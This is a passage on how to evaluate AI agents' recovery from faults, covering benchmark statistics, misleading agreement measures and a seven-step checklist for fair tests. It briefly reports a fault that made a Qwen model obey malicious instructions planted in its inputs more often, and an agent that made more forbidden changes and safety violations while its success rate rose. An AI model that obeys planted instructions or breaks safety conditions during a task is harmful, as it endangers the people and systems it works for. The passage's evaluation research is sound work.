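Some damaged models wrote tool calls in the wrong format. On the one benchmark that allowed several turns, two Qwen models still completed the task in 24% and 26% of such runs, by detecting that nothing had changed or by rereading the tool's instructions. A Granite model did so in 3%. No model recovered when the damage made it repeat a single token until it hit the length limit. These rates include tasks that the undamaged model would also have failed, so they probably understate recovery. *UndoBench*'s paired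 runs avoid this problem.

Success rates also missed much of the effect of the faults. On smart-home tasks, accuracy fell only from 75.6% to 71.4%, but the models produced 51% more text. Averages also masked how harmful a single fault could be. Random damage barely changed how often one Qwen model obeyed malicious instructions planted in its inputs. But when Rubey and colleagues picked one fault that had made the model obey such instructions and tested it on every task, the rate rose from 31% to 43%, while the model remained as good at its ordinary work. An adversary who could choose the fault could therefore do more harm than the average for random damage suggests.

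### When agreement hides failure

Some evaluations start several recovery actions from the same saved failure and record which one does best. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) prove in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* that the same action can win repeated trials, which makes the result look reliable, even when almost all recovery attempts fail.

Suppose action A succeeds 90% of the time and action B 80%. In another setting, A succeeds 20% of the time and B 10%. The table gives the chance of each result when each action runs once.

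| Result | A 90%, B 80% | A 20%, B 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Only A succeeds | 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% | 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% |
| Only B succeeds | 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% | 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% |
| Tie | 74% | 74% |

The distribution of winners is the same in both settings for any number of trials, because swapping successes with failures, and A with B, turns one setting into the other without changing which action is ahead. Most ties in the first setting occur because both actions succeed, and most in the second because both fail, but a record of winners doesn't show the difference.

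Xu and colleagues found the same effect in practice. They took 12 saved failures from RecoveryBench, a set of states in which agents had gone wrong on command-line tasks, and had three GPT-5.6 models retry, check the work or hand over to a new agent. For one model, Luna, separate trials agreed on the best action 85.4% of the time, but the chosen actions succeeded only 1.4% of the time. Every agreement was a tie in which all the actions had failed. More than half of the 864 runs ended because a model didn't follow the test's required format, so the low success rate isn't purely a measure of recovery.

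RecoveryBench doesn't sort its failures by novelty, so the experiment doesn't test any one grade of novelty, but the proof applies to every grade. Xu and colleagues recommend reporting agreement together with the success rate on fresh trials, the average success of all the actions, and the share of comparisons in which every action failed. They also show that confirming a winner can take many trials. Their test nearly always confirmed a winner that led by 40 percentage points with 128 trials per action, but when the lead was 6 points, even 512 trials were almost never enough.

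### A fair test

1. Freeze the library, the selector and the software around them. State which grade of novelty the test covers, and report each grade separately.
2. Hold out whole kinds of fault. If the builders have seen a closed drawer, a different closed drawer tests only a new arrangement. Someone who didn't build the library should choose the held-out kinds.
3. Run each task with and without the fault, and with and without the library, using the same model and the same limits. Zhan and colleagues allowed 12 tool calls per run and counted MedGuard's own calls towards the total, so extra calls couldn't explain its gains. If the agent has had recovery training, compare it with one that had the same amount of ordinary training. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), recovery training also raised success on tasks with no inherited error from 9.2% to 24.5%, so part of any gain may be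 general improvement.
4. Try each fault on several tasks. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, found that the same faults could ruin one task and leave another unaffected.
5. Test the skills alone and then in chains, starting each skill from where the previous one really ended. As with the household robot, skills that work well alone can still leave most of a plan unfinished.
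6. Inspect the result without relying on the agent's report, which also catches silent failures. Count harmful actions separately from success. MedGuard raised one Llama model's success rate, but the number of runs in which that model made a forbidden change or broke another safety condition rose from 125 to 174 out of 202.
7. Record the time and the number of actions, including the slowest cases. Agents in Duan and colleagues' desktop tasks typically recovered within two steps, but one recovery took 78.

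The number of held-out kinds of failure limits how much the test can show. Suppose a library recovers from 7 out of 10. If those ten are a random sample of new kinds, the true recovery rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. In the example with 40 setbacks, that means between 13% and 73% of tasks would fail. Running each fault a hundred times wouldn't narrow the range much, because there would still be only ten kinds. If the library recovered from 70 out of 100 kinds, the range would shrink to between 35% and 55% of tasks failing.

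Somebody also had to think of the held-out kinds of failure. A builder with a long failure log can come closer to testing unlisted failures by splitting the log by date, then building the library from the earlier failures and testing it on kinds that appear only later. But if 5% of failures are of a new kind, the last 100 would include only about five of them, so this test needs thousands of failures.
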